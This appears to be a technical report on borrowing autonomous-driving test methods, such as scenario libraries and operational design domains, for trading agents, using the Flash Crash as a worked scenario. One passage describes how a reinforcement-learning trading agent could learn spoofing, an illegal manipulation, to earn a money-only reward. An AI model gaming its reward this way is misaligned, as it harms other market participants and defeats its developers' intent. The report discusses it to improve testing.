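# Testing trading agents with methods from autonomous driving: scenario libraries, operational design domains and domain randomization

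## What are the two testing problems, and who has compared them?

Builders of automated vehicles and automated trading programs face a similar problem. Both kinds of software act without a human approving every decision, among participants the builders do not control, and the failures that matter most are rare.

Developers of automated vehicles test them partly on public roads and partly in simulation. They keep a scenario library, an organised collection of traffic situations, and test each new version of the software on it. They state an operational design domain, which is the range of roads, weather and speeds they designed the system for. Some also train driving software by domain randomization, using a simulator that sets parameters such as road grip at random for each run. Trading firms also test their programs, using past market data or simulated markets. It is an open question how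 far the driving methods would help them. In this report, the agent under test is the program being tested, in either field.

### Why road driving is not enough

The obvious way to find out whether a car is safe is to drive it and count the accidents. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much driving that would take. American roads saw 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose that a driving system has the same chance F of a fatal failure in every mile. Its chance of covering n miles without one is then (1 − F)^n. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, a developer needs enough clean miles that a system with rate F would have managed them with a probability of only 1 − C. Solving for n gives

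n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

With C at 95% and F at 1.09 in 100 million, n comes to about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. (At 95% confidence the formula is close to three divided by the failure rate, which makes it easy to redo for other rates.)

That figure is a minimum, because it applies only if nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a developer has to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock calculate that less severe events require far less driving, with 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Their argument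 is about rare outcomes, so road tests can still measure common ones.

The human benchmark also varies over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an American fatality rate of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the upper rate, the required distance by the same formula is about 214 million miles, which is not a substantive difference.

Fleet size has changed much more. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Those miles do not answer the question, although the total is close to 275 million. Waymo drove them as a working taxi service, so they could not have been the test that came before release. They also do not meet the condition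 of zero deaths. *Data*, a news article on the company's record in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him. Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo car was at fault, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the same statistics require about 435 million miles. Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes.

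Autonomous cars have driven enough miles to compare their rate of ordinary crashes with that of human drivers, much as the 2016 calculation implied. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million autonomous miles.

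The mileage argument also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, an assumption that will matter a good deal for trading. Lorenzo Strigini notes this in a message that Jones (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) quotes on a system-safety mailing list. Under a strict reading, the count starts again after a substantial software update or a move to a city with different traffic.

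Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to supplement road driving with other methods, including simulation and scenario testing, and developers have broadly done so. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, calls exhaustive real-world testing costly, impractical and dangerous, and describes simulation as the essential approach, with scenarios that engineers write at several levels of abstraction. A simulator can produce a child running out from behind a parked van a thousand times in an afternoon, but the simulated child and van may not be realistic enough.

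### How a trading agent works

Most stock and futures exchanges run on a limit order book, which lists the buy and sell orders waiting at each price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best orders in the book.

Suppose the highest resting buy order for a share is at $10.00, and the book holds sell orders for 100 shares at $10.01, 200 at $10.02 and 500 at $10.05. A market order to buy 300 shares uses up the first two levels, at an average price of just under $10.02, and leaves $10.05 as the lowest offer. Traders call this effect of an order on the price market impact. It usually continues after the trade, as other participants see the purchase, may suspect that more is coming, and raise their own prices. The size of the effect depends on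 the size of the order and on how much the book holds.

A trading agent monitors this book and decides whether to send an order, at what price and for how many shares, and when to cancel it. In older programs, a programmer wrote the rules for those decisions. An agent trained with reinforcement learning acquires them through trial and error. Its policy is a function that takes in what the agent observes (the book, its current holdings, the time left to finish a task) and returns an action. During training, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, such as its profit less a penalty for risk. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

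A reward of this kind measures only money, so a policy may earn it in ways its developer didn't intend. One example is spoofing, an illegal form of manipulation in which a trader places orders he means to cancel before anyone can trade against them. Someone who wants to sell might post several large buy orders a little below the current price. Other traders take them for real demand and bid higher. The spoofer sells to them at the better price and cancels his buy orders. A learning agent could in principle learn to do the same without anyone programming it to, provided that other participants in its training market respond to the orders they see.

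### Replay and reaction

That proviso separates the two main kinds of test environment. Historical replay plays back recorded data, which does not respond to the agent. In a reactive simulator, other participants, or at least prices, respond to what the agent does.

Suppose a developer replays a recorded drive in which the test car was going at 40 miles per hour with a van close behind. The new software brakes earlier than the old one did. The van never slowed in the recording, so in the replay it hits the car. A real driver would very probably have avoided the collision. A reactive simulator models the van's driver, so the van brakes too.

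Replay misleads in trading for the same reason, though the error often makes the agent look better than it is. If the agent above buys its 300 shares in a replay, the next snapshot of recorded data still shows 100 shares on offer at $10.01 and 200 at $10.02, because nobody bought them in the recorded market. The agent can then buy them again. A developer can program the simulator to remove the shares the agent has bought, but can't recover how other traders would have reacted to the purchase. Spoofing can't be profitable in a pure replay, because the recorded traders never see the false orders, so a replay test could pass an agent that would spoof in a live market. In a reactive simulator, simulated traders can raise their prices after a purchase or be misled by a false order.

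A reactive simulator is not always better than replay, because its participants follow a model of how drivers or traders behave, and that model may be poor. Replay starts from real events and stays close to them as long as the agent does nearly what the original driver did, or trades in amounts too small for others to notice.

Both kinds of test leave a sim-to-real gap, the difference between the agent's behaviour or results in the simulator and in the real setting. A car that learned to brake on simulated wet asphalt with too much grip will stop too late on a real wet road. A trading agent may look profitable because the simulator fills its resting orders whenever the price touches them. On a real exchange, the agent's order often waits behind earlier orders at the same price.

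### Who has compared the two fields

The earlier comparison was with aircraft and power stations rather than cars. In *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*, written for the UK government's Foresight project on computer trading, Cliff (2011) reviewed a proposed European rule. The background was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Many observers attributed the crash to interactions among trading programs written without bad intent. The rule, Clause 17.2 of the draft MiFID2 directive, would have required every firm engaged in algorithmic trading to describe its strategies to its regulator at least once a year.

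Cliff asked what a regulator could do with such descriptions. He distinguished descriptions of what a program computes, of the steps by which it does so, and of the full implementation, down to code libraries and hardware. Errors can arise between these levels, so only the last shows what the firm's machines are running. He drew on safety-critical engineering, where builders of aerospace systems and nuclear controllers install several redundant control systems, sometimes with different chips and separate engineering teams, so that one fault cannot disable them all. They also use formal methods, in which software checks a mathematical model of the program against its requirements before another tool generates the code. To the best of Cliff's knowledge, no developer of trading algorithms was doing this. A regulator could demand it, but that would shift the cost to the firms, and the cost would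 perhaps be prohibitive.

His more serious objection is that algorithms change. A firm could describe one algorithm on 1 January, replace it on 2 January, and leave the regulator uninformed for the rest of the year. Programs that learn while they trade are harder still, because their behaviour may change even if their code does not. Strigini's condition for the mileage argument is that both the system and its use stay the same, and neither does here.

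Even with a perfect description of one program, the regulator could not tell whether it endangers an orderly market, because that depends on how the program interacts with every other participant. Cliff wrote that the regulator could maintain an accurate simulation of the whole market, including human traders, and test each algorithm in it before release. He compared this to founding a national weather service, which would cost several hundred million euros to set up and then about as much to run as the UK Meteorological Office, which had a budget of over £150 million a year. He put the total across the EU at close to one billion euros a year and recommended deleting the clause. His estimate rests on that analogy, without itemised costs, and is for a public authority simulating the whole market. A firm that wants to examine only its own agent could use a simpler simulator, but testing the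 agent properly would still require a model of the other participants.

The comparison with cars comes from a law paper, *Driverless Finance* (Allen, 2020). Allen observed that developers test driverless cars extensively before selling them, to protect bystanders as well as passengers, while safety comes up much less in discussions of financial algorithms. Financial crises also harm bystanders, who lose jobs and sometimes their health. Allen also compared unusual market conditions to the "edge cases" of driving, which are situations that a car seldom meets and may handle badly without specific training. In both, a machine-learning system may react quite differently from a human, and its developers may be unable to predict or explain the reaction.

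Allen therefore argued for precaution, meaning that policy should lean towards avoiding serious harm even when nobody can say how likely the harm is. Regulators could require financial algorithms to take account of improbable but disastrous events, and could require approval of the algorithms before firms use them. She did not ask for conclusive proof of safety, which she thought was probably unattainable. The article is openly one-sided because Allen wrote it as a counterweight to a literature that had dwelt on the benefits of financial technology.

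Allen and Cliff differ on approval before use. Cliff thought that quality assurance was the firms' own job, and that a serious regulator would end up needing the simulated market. Allen's answer, so far as she has one, is to supervise how firms develop their algorithms and to accept less than certainty. A lot depends on how much a limited test can reveal. If a modest set of simulated situations exposes most of the dangerous behaviour, approval need not cost as much as Cliff feared. But approval might be only weak evidence of safety if the danger lies mainly in interactions that no modest simulation reproduces.

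Cliff's review and Allen's case for precaution don't settle this, because both compare regulation rather than test methods. Neither specifies a scenario to run, a parameter to vary or a score that an agent must reach. Little work has applied the driving methods themselves to trading agents, and what exists is recent.

The analogy is also weakest where the methods rely on it most, in how the environment responds to the agent. The grip of a wet road does not depend on the car's driving policy. Other drivers do react to an automated car, and some may learn that it always gives way, but few of them make money from its habits. In a market, the agent's own orders help to set the price at which it trades, and a counterparty who works out its habits can make money from them for as long as they last. This raises the question of which parts of the driving methods depend on an environment that does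 not learn from the agent and on prices that the agent does not move.

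## How does a scenario library work, and what would one for trading contain?

Scenarios in a library are first written in ordinary language and then converted into files a simulator can run. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) sets out the steps in between, and much later work on scenario testing uses its terms. It starts from a conflict in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. Early in development, experts meet to list hazards, and they need descriptions they can read and argue about. Later, test engineers need exact numbers in a form a machine can execute. No single notation does both jobs well, so Menzel and colleagues proposed three levels of detail.

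### From a sentence to a test run

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, for example a car following a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, on a curve. The words come from a fixed vocabulary, so an engineer can create a new scenario by replacing "two-lane" with "three-lane" or "curve" with "straight". The vocabulary depends on the product. For motorway software it has to cover weather, whereas for software that parks a car in a garage it may only need to cover the building.

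A logical scenario turns those words into parameters, each with a range of values. The road gets a lane width and a curve radius, and each vehicle gets a position along the lane. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is ahead of the car's. The engineer can also state how often each value occurs in reality and link parameters that vary together, such as lane width and curve radius.

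Testers can run only concrete scenarios, which fix one value for every parameter. A continuous range contains infinitely many values, so testers have to choose which ones to run.

A concrete scenario describes what happens around the car but not what the car should do, so its outcome remains open, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), following the specification ISO/PAS 21448, defines a test case as a scenario with pass and fail criteria. For the car behind the truck, a criterion might be that the gap never falls below a set distance. ISO 26262 also calls for the acceptable variations in behaviour, because two competent drivers would not brake at exactly the same moment.

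Hungar (2018), in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing*, used the levels to organise a search for dangerous situations. One example is the cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead of the car under test. He starts from a rough storyboard, formalises it as a class of possible events, tests many instances of the class and picks out the critical ones. The results go into a risk chart that lists each hazard's exposure, criticality and severity, with a sum for the overall risk.

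The terms have since entered international standards. According to *Hi Drive Driving Scenario Concept V1.0*, from the European research project Hi-Drive, ISO 34501 uses "functional", "logical" and "concrete" and adds "abstract" for a formal, machine-readable version of the verbal description. Its companion standards cover a framework for safety evaluation (ISO 34502, from 2022), the description of operating conditions (ISO 34503, from 2023) and the categories of scenarios (ISO 34504, from 2024).

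PEGASUS, a government-funded German research project, built an assessment procedure around logical scenarios. Form, who presented the project, said its central question was how safe is safe enough, and how developers can verify that a vehicle consistently performs at that level. As PEGASUS (2019) outlines the procedure, researchers convert recorded driving into a common data format, calculate metrics and assign each recorded situation to a logical scenario. A database holds the logical scenarios with their parameter ranges. Engineers then vary the parameters and run the resulting tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on real roads. The project described the result as a contribution to a safety statement, and that modest claim is probably right.

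### Layers, recordings and file formats

PEGASUS divided the driving scene into six layers because engineers who describe a scene from memory forget things. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) extended the model from motorways to cities by adding roadside structures, traffic-light states and more kinds of moving object. The road column below follows the version in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), and the market column is one possible translation of it.

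| Layer | Road | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network, signs and signals | Exchange rules, such as the smallest price step and the priority of orders |
| 2 | Roadside structures | Linked markets, such as the shares behind an index future |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Trading halts and temporary price limits |
| 4 | Vehicles, pedestrians and other moving objects | Participants and their orders |
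| 5 | Weather and other environmental conditions | News, scheduled announcements, time of day |
| 6 | Digital information, such as maps and radio messages | Market data feeds and their delays |

The fifth layer, which includes weather, fits trading worst. Drivers don't cause the weather, but the participants in layer 4 produce high volatility and thin order books, even though these can feel like external conditions to a trader.

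Experts can fill a library by combining the terms of the vocabulary, but they will miss situations that nobody has thought of. Recordings help to find these. Zlocki (2019) listed field trials, test drives and accident records as sources for the PEGASUS database, and Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues expected the database to reduce the effort of approving a vehicle for sale. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains how a recording enters a library. An analyst finds a concrete scenario in the data and compares its values with the ranges of the existing logical scenarios. If the values fit within the ranges of one, the concrete scenario becomes an instance of it. Otherwise, the analyst creates a new logical scenario.

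Some driving scenarios are based on vehicle approval rules, such as UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and brake a car within its lane on a motorway. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) reports that a car manufacturer derived logical scenarios for such a system from a UN regulation. *The ConScenD Dataset* instead extracts concrete scenarios for Regulation No. 157 from highD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic.

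To run a concrete scenario, engineers convert it into files that a simulator can read. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) names two formats, OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO, both from the standards body ASAM. OpenDRIVE describes the road, and OpenSCENARIO describes the road users and the order of their actions, such as the stages of an overtaking manoeuvre. A shared format lets one developer run another's scenarios. But *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) notes that OpenSCENARIO contains no driver model, so the simulator must supply any driver behaviour that the file leaves unspecified. Two simulators could therefore produce different traffic from the same file.

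### What trading rules already require

EU law already requires trading firms to test their algorithms. Several articles of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, cover this testing.

Under Article 5, a firm must have a clear testing method before it deploys an algorithm or substantially updates one. The method has to ensure that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it continues to work in stressed markets. Article 6 requires conformance tests, which check that the program interacts with the exchange's matching system as intended and processes the exchange's data correctly. Under Article 7, firms must do the behavioural tests in an environment separate from their live systems, either their own or one that an exchange or vendor provides. (Other articles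 require order limits and a means of cancelling all orders at once.)

Only Article 10 gives numbers. It requires the firm to run its systems once a year at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and at twice its highest trading volume in that period. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, repeats these multiples and describes them as tests of the capacity to process messages and trades.

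Capacity is worth testing because an overloaded program may act on old prices or lose track of its own orders. But neither volume test measures how the program's orders move the price or how it reacts when other participants leave, so a program can handle twice its record load without an error and still sell into an almost empty order book.

Article 10's broader wording, "increased order flows or market stresses", leaves room for a firm to add simulated crashes to the volume runs, since the firm designs the tests. Article 5 practically requires such a test, because a firm can hardly show that its algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading without putting it in a market that might become disorderly. But the regulation does not specify any market event to simulate or any result that the algorithm must achieve. ESMA counts scenario analysis among the tests required by RTS 6 and the companion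 rules for trading venues, but its section on testing lists no scenarios either. The venue rules, in the text that Better Regulation reproduces, do call for "adverse scenarios" to verify hardware, software and communications.

The guidance is more useful on the problem Cliff raised, that a firm can change its algorithm the day after describing it. Firms must retest after every material change. ESMA suggests they consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A stored library would make retesting much easier, because the firm could run the same scenarios on each retrained version and look for differences.

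### The Flash Crash as a scenario

The Flash Crash is an obvious first entry for such a library, partly because US market regulators have published an official account of its causes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the findings that SEC and CFTC staff released on 30 September 2010.

A large investor wanted to protect a holding of shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the summary, puts the sale at $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. Automated liquidity providers, who normally keep buy and sell orders in the book, paused as prices moved sharply. The official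 report has a full section on the withdrawal of key participants and the loss of liquidity that followed, according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*. The disruption spread from the futures to individual shares, and the Dow closed 348 points down even after the recovery, as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports.

Under the 9% rule, the market has to trade about 833,000 contracts before the program has sold 75,000. If the market traded 10,000 contracts a minute, the sale would take 83 minutes. To finish in 20 minutes, the program needed the market to trade an average of nearly 42,000 a minute.

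Its own sales could help to produce that volume. Suppose that ordinary trading contributes B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to m further trades as short-term traders pass it among themselves. Total volume in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09 × (1 + m) × V(t − 1),

which settles at B / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + m)). With no such passing on, volume ends up about 10% above B. When m is 5, volume more than doubles, and the program sells more than twice as fast, although nobody new has arrived who wants to keep the contracts. Above an m of about 10, volume grows every minute without settling. A real market is far more complicated than this, but the calculation shows how a seller can mistake activity for demand. One of the official lessons, which *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints, is that high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity.

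The volume tests in RTS 6 would have revealed little about this program. It sold about 3,750 contracts a minute, as its user had instructed, and a test at twice that volume would have shown only whether it could process 7,500 a minute.

Suppose the agent under test is a market maker, which continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. In one possible functional scenario, the agent is trading an index future while a large seller sells the same future at a fixed share of recent volume, regardless of price. The order book is thinner than usual, and when the price falls quickly, other liquidity providers cancel their orders and stay out of the market for a time.

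The logical scenario gives six parameters their ranges, and the concrete scenario chooses a value for each.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sale | 10,000 to 100,000 contracts | 75,000 |
| Seller's share of the previous minute's volume | 1% to 20% | 9% |
| Buy orders in the book at the start, relative to an ordinary day | 10% to 100% | 40% |
| One-minute price fall at which liquidity providers withdraw | 0.2% to 2% | 0.5% |
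| Time for which they stay out | 5 seconds to 10 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Delay in the agent's market data | 1 to 1,000 milliseconds | 20 |

The sale and the 9% rate come from the official account, and the other concrete values are illustrative. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* notes that a functional scenario covers a larger space than the logical scenario engineers derive from it. That is true here, because "a large seller" could also describe one that sells faster as the price falls, which none of the six parameters can express.

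The pass criterion is harder to choose for a trading agent than for a car, where everyone agrees that a collision is bad. A tester could run the scenario many times with the agent and many times without it. To protect the market, the average lowest price with the agent present could be required to be no more than 0.1% below the average without it. To protect the firm, the agent's own holding could be required never to exceed 2,000 contracts. However, an agent that cancels all its orders at the first sign of trouble would probably pass, although mass withdrawal contributed to the 2010 flash crash. A regulator might therefore want the agent to keep some orders in the book, while the firm could reasonably reply that no rule should oblige it to keep buying as the price falls. Scenario testing can't settle that disagreement, but whoever writes the pass criterion has to take a position on it.

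Building the scenario from recorded data would also have been difficult. A camera above a motorway records the lane change, with the speeds and distances that the logical scenario needs. Order book records show orders and prices, but usually not who sent each order or why. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that some 250 firms traded E-minis between 2pm and 3pm that day, and that the regulators had noticed one that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. The regulators could see this because they had data on individual firms, but they still needed months to establish how that firm's algorithm worked. A developer with ordinary market data would have found a fall in price and a surge in volume, and would have had to guess the rest.

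### Choosing which runs to do

If each of the six parameters takes ten values, there are a million concrete scenarios. At one minute each, they would take 694 days to run on one machine.

Menzel and colleagues cite work by Schuldt on ways to choose fewer runs. An engineer can group values that the system should treat alike and test one from each group, or concentrate on the boundaries between groups. For the market maker, testing one-minute falls just below and just above the withdrawal threshold is more informative than testing two falls well below it. Schuldt also proposes combinatorial methods, which select runs so that certain combinations of values occur at least once.

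A common choice is to cover every pair. For any two parameters there are 100 pairs of values, and a single run contains only one of them, so pair coverage needs at least 100 runs. A simple construction needs only slightly more. Give each parameter eleven values, numbered 0 to 10, and number the parameters 0 to 5. For every a and b from 0 to 10, do one run in which parameter i takes the value

(a + i × b) mod 11,

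the remainder after division by 11. Because 11 is a prime number, the values of any two parameters determine a and b, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one of the 121 runs. With only ten real values, the engineer can let the eleventh repeat one of the others. The whole set takes about two hours.

This saving leaves most three-way combinations untested, because any three parameters have 1,000 combinations of values and 121 runs can include at most 121 of them. A failure that needs three conditions at once is plausible, since the Flash Crash combined a fast seller, a thinning book and liquidity providers who withdrew. The gap is more serious when the dangerous region is narrow. If the agent fails whenever three parameters are each among their worst three values out of ten, that region makes up 2.7% of the space, and 121 runs chosen at random would hit it about three times on average.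 They would very likely miss a failure that occurs only at a single exact combination.

Menzel and colleagues point out that the combinatorial approach lacks a way to determine what coverage is meaningful. A developer could correctly report that he has tested every pair of values in this one logical scenario. But if nobody has added a crash that starts with a false news report to the library, those tests would not show how the agent handles one.

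### Why the script should leave out the price

A cut-in is fairly easy to script. The engineer can specify that a car 30 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling 20 kilometres per hour slower than the tested car, moves across within three seconds. Once the other driver starts to move across, little that the tested car does will change the manoeuvre, so the engineer can fix the other car's whole path in advance and still have a believable test.

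A developer might try to script the Flash Crash in the same way, with a price that falls by 5% over five minutes. Suppose the agent decides the fall is excessive and buys 5,000 contracts in a minute when the large seller sells 3,750. The scripted price keeps falling on schedule, even though the agent has bought more than the seller sold. Historical replay has the same weakness. Menzel and colleagues also require test scenarios to contain no inconsistencies, and this one becomes inconsistent once the agent trades.

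*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* distinguishes between concrete scenarios at the level of trajectories and at the level of attributes. A trajectory gives a participant's whole movement over time, while attributes are single values such as a starting speed. A scripted price path is a trajectory. The six parameters in the table above are attributes, and all describe causes, such as the seller's orders, the depth of the book, the rule by which other liquidity providers withdraw and the delay in the data. The simulator works out the price from these causes and the agent's own orders. It also works out how long the sale takes, which depends on volume because of the 9% rule, and when the other liquidity providers withdraw, since an agent that slows the fall may keep them in the market.

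The drawback is that the crash may not happen. If the simulated price dips by 0.3% and recovers, the agent faces a much easier test than the developer intended. To guard against this, the developer can first run each concrete scenario without the agent and keep only those in which the price falls by, say, at least 3%. If hardly any qualify, either the ranges are too mild or the simulated participants are too calm. The scenario file should also identify the model of the participants and its version, because the same file can produce different price movements with different models, just as an OpenSCENARIO file can produce different traffic in different simulators.

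Simulated traders usually make some decisions at random, so the same six values produce a different price path each time unless the developer also fixes the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable only if the agent acts in the same way. Two versions of the market maker that start from the same values and seed will trade at different prices soon after their orders first differ, so a developer has to compare their average results over many seeds. With 20 seeds for each scenario, the 121 runs become 2,420, which take about 40 hours.

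## Can a trading agent have an operational design domain?

A scenario library can show how an agent behaves in a given market, but not which markets it should trade in. Developers of automated vehicles answer the corresponding question with an operational design domain, which states the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in. A trading firm could write one for its agent fairly easily. Deciding what the agent should do when the market leaves those conditions is much harder, because a trading agent has no equivalent of a car pulling over.

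### How a vehicle's domain works

The term comes from J3016, a standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) defines the domain as the operating conditions for which developers specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. These can include limits on weather, place, time of day and the kind of road or traffic. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. (SAE revised the standard in 2021.)

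ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) explains how to specify a domain. The developer chooses attributes from three groups: fixed scenery such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions such as weather and light, and dynamic elements, meaning the traffic and the vehicle itself. Every attribute needs an objective measure, so "light rain" is defined as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can depend on each other; for example, a vehicle may be allowed to drive at 70 kilometres per hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. They can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. If the developer includes a zone, everything inside it belongs to the domain unless the developer explicitly excludes it, so a forgotten exclusion makes the domain larger than intended.

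No written domain covers everything that can happen where the vehicle will be driving, so the vehicle needs a plan for conditions outside it. While driving, the system compares current conditions with the domain, and it should predict when it will leave the domain early enough to respond. ISO gives it three options: switch to a degraded mode, ask a person to take over, or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

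SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as one that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip. Depending on what went wrong, the vehicle may stop in its lane, move to the hard shoulder or drive itself back to the depot. At SAE level 3, the system asks a person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At level 4, it must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without human help. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer who can't demonstrate enough safety within the defined operating conditions may have to restrict them further.

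The domain also helps organise the scenario library. ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where, for example, the system should not switch on.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to aircraft by describing a domain as a region of numerical parameters, which suits markets better than a list of road types. Its example is a subsystem for take-off, with speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The example assumes that too little take-off data exists for altitudes below sea level, so the learned model's domain starts at sea level. Similarly, if a trading agent's training data contains few minutes in which the price moved by more than 0.4%, the agent's domain should probably end at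 0.4%, even if its simulated profits look good beyond that point.

Kaakai and colleagues also use the term "novelty" for data that falls inside every stated range but belongs outside the domain, because the description lacks a parameter that would exclude it. An example could be a market in the second before traders react to a false news report, when its volatility and order book may still look ordinary.

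### Proposals to use domains in finance

The most detailed proposal comes from Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft dated September. (Hsu is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main US bank supervisors.) They propose a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile, for each AI agent that a financial firm deploys. The profile claims that the agent is reliable only within the boundary

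S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

Here T is the agent's autonomy tier, O is its operational design domain, and A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action it may and may not take. C is its control envelope, meaning safeguards such as transaction caps and a tested kill switch. The claim no longer applies if the agent operates outside any of these. According to the draft, a claim about an agent needs more conditions than one about a self-driving car because an agent can take many more kinds of action.

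The tiers run from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without real-time human approval. At T1 a person starts each action, and at T2 a person approves each material one. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. The tier depends on what people actually do, so a nominal T2 agent counts as T3 if the logs show that people approve everything by reflex. A market maker that changes its quotes many times a second can only be T4, since nobody could approve each order. When a T4 agent cannot continue, it must put itself into a defined and tested safe state "to the extent possible", a qualification that matters a good deal in trading.

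Hsu and colleagues define the domain by use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. Their appendix lists 52 use cases, six of them in capital markets: writing research, choosing how to execute orders, resolving settlement problems after a trade, processing corporate actions such as share splits, handling margin calls and taking on institutional clients. The list does not include market making or mention volatility, spread or depth. The draft's example of boundary detection is a market-research agent that should refuse to act on margin calls. This boundary separates tasks, so a market-making agent that kept quoting through a crash would not cross it.

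The draft calls its list preliminary, so a firm could add market conditions to it. That would be worthwhile because the profile's claim about the agent's domain can fail, which happens if the agent carries on after leaving that domain. The profile also expires, which helps with Cliff's worry about algorithms that change after the firm has described them. In both of the draft's worked examples, it lasts one month or until a material change to the model, its tools or its controls, whichever comes first. The draft offers a procedure rather than results, and calls compiling profiles for real deployments the next step.

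*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) had earlier proposed operational design domains for AI systems in general. Its taxonomy includes finance as one of 17 application areas but contains no market conditions either. The paper's distinction between safety and intent is more useful here. An assessor has to examine safety and intent separately because a system can do exactly what its owner wanted and still harm other people. For example, a market maker that withdraws from a falling market may be protecting its firm as intended while making the fall worse for everyone else.

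*Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Romanova, 2024), a paper on AI systems as company directors, remarks in passing that high-frequency trading already has a special operating context. This context consists of disclosure, internal testing, monitoring and structural features of the trading process, and Romanova compares it to the dedicated infrastructure of railways and aviation. The comparison has some merit, because an exchange can halt trading, a kind of control that nobody has over the weather on a road. But these measures mostly regulate firms and venues, and they don't specify the conditions in which a particular agent may trade.

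### A sample domain for a market maker

None of these proposals specifies the market conditions. The table below does so, with illustrative limits, for the market maker in the Flash Crash scenario, which trades a single index future. A firm would set its own limits from its data and tests. The spread is the gap between the best buy and sell prices, and the depth is the number of contracts waiting near them.

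| Attribute | Inside the domain | Live measurement | At the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The most traded contract of one index future | Contract code on each outgoing order | Block the order |
| Venue and session | One exchange, continuous trading, until 10 minutes before the close | Exchange status messages and a synchronised clock | Reduce the position beforehand, then stop quoting |
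| Volatility | Price range over the past minute below 0.4% | Highest minus lowest midpoint of the best prices | Halve quotes at 0.25%; from 0.4%, only reduce the position |
| Spread | At most 4 price steps, averaged over 10 seconds | Order book without the agent's own orders | Halve quotes at 3 steps; above 4, only reduce the position |
| Depth | At least 500 contracts on each side within 5 price steps | Order book without the agent's own orders | Shrink quotes below 1,000; below 500, only reduce the position |
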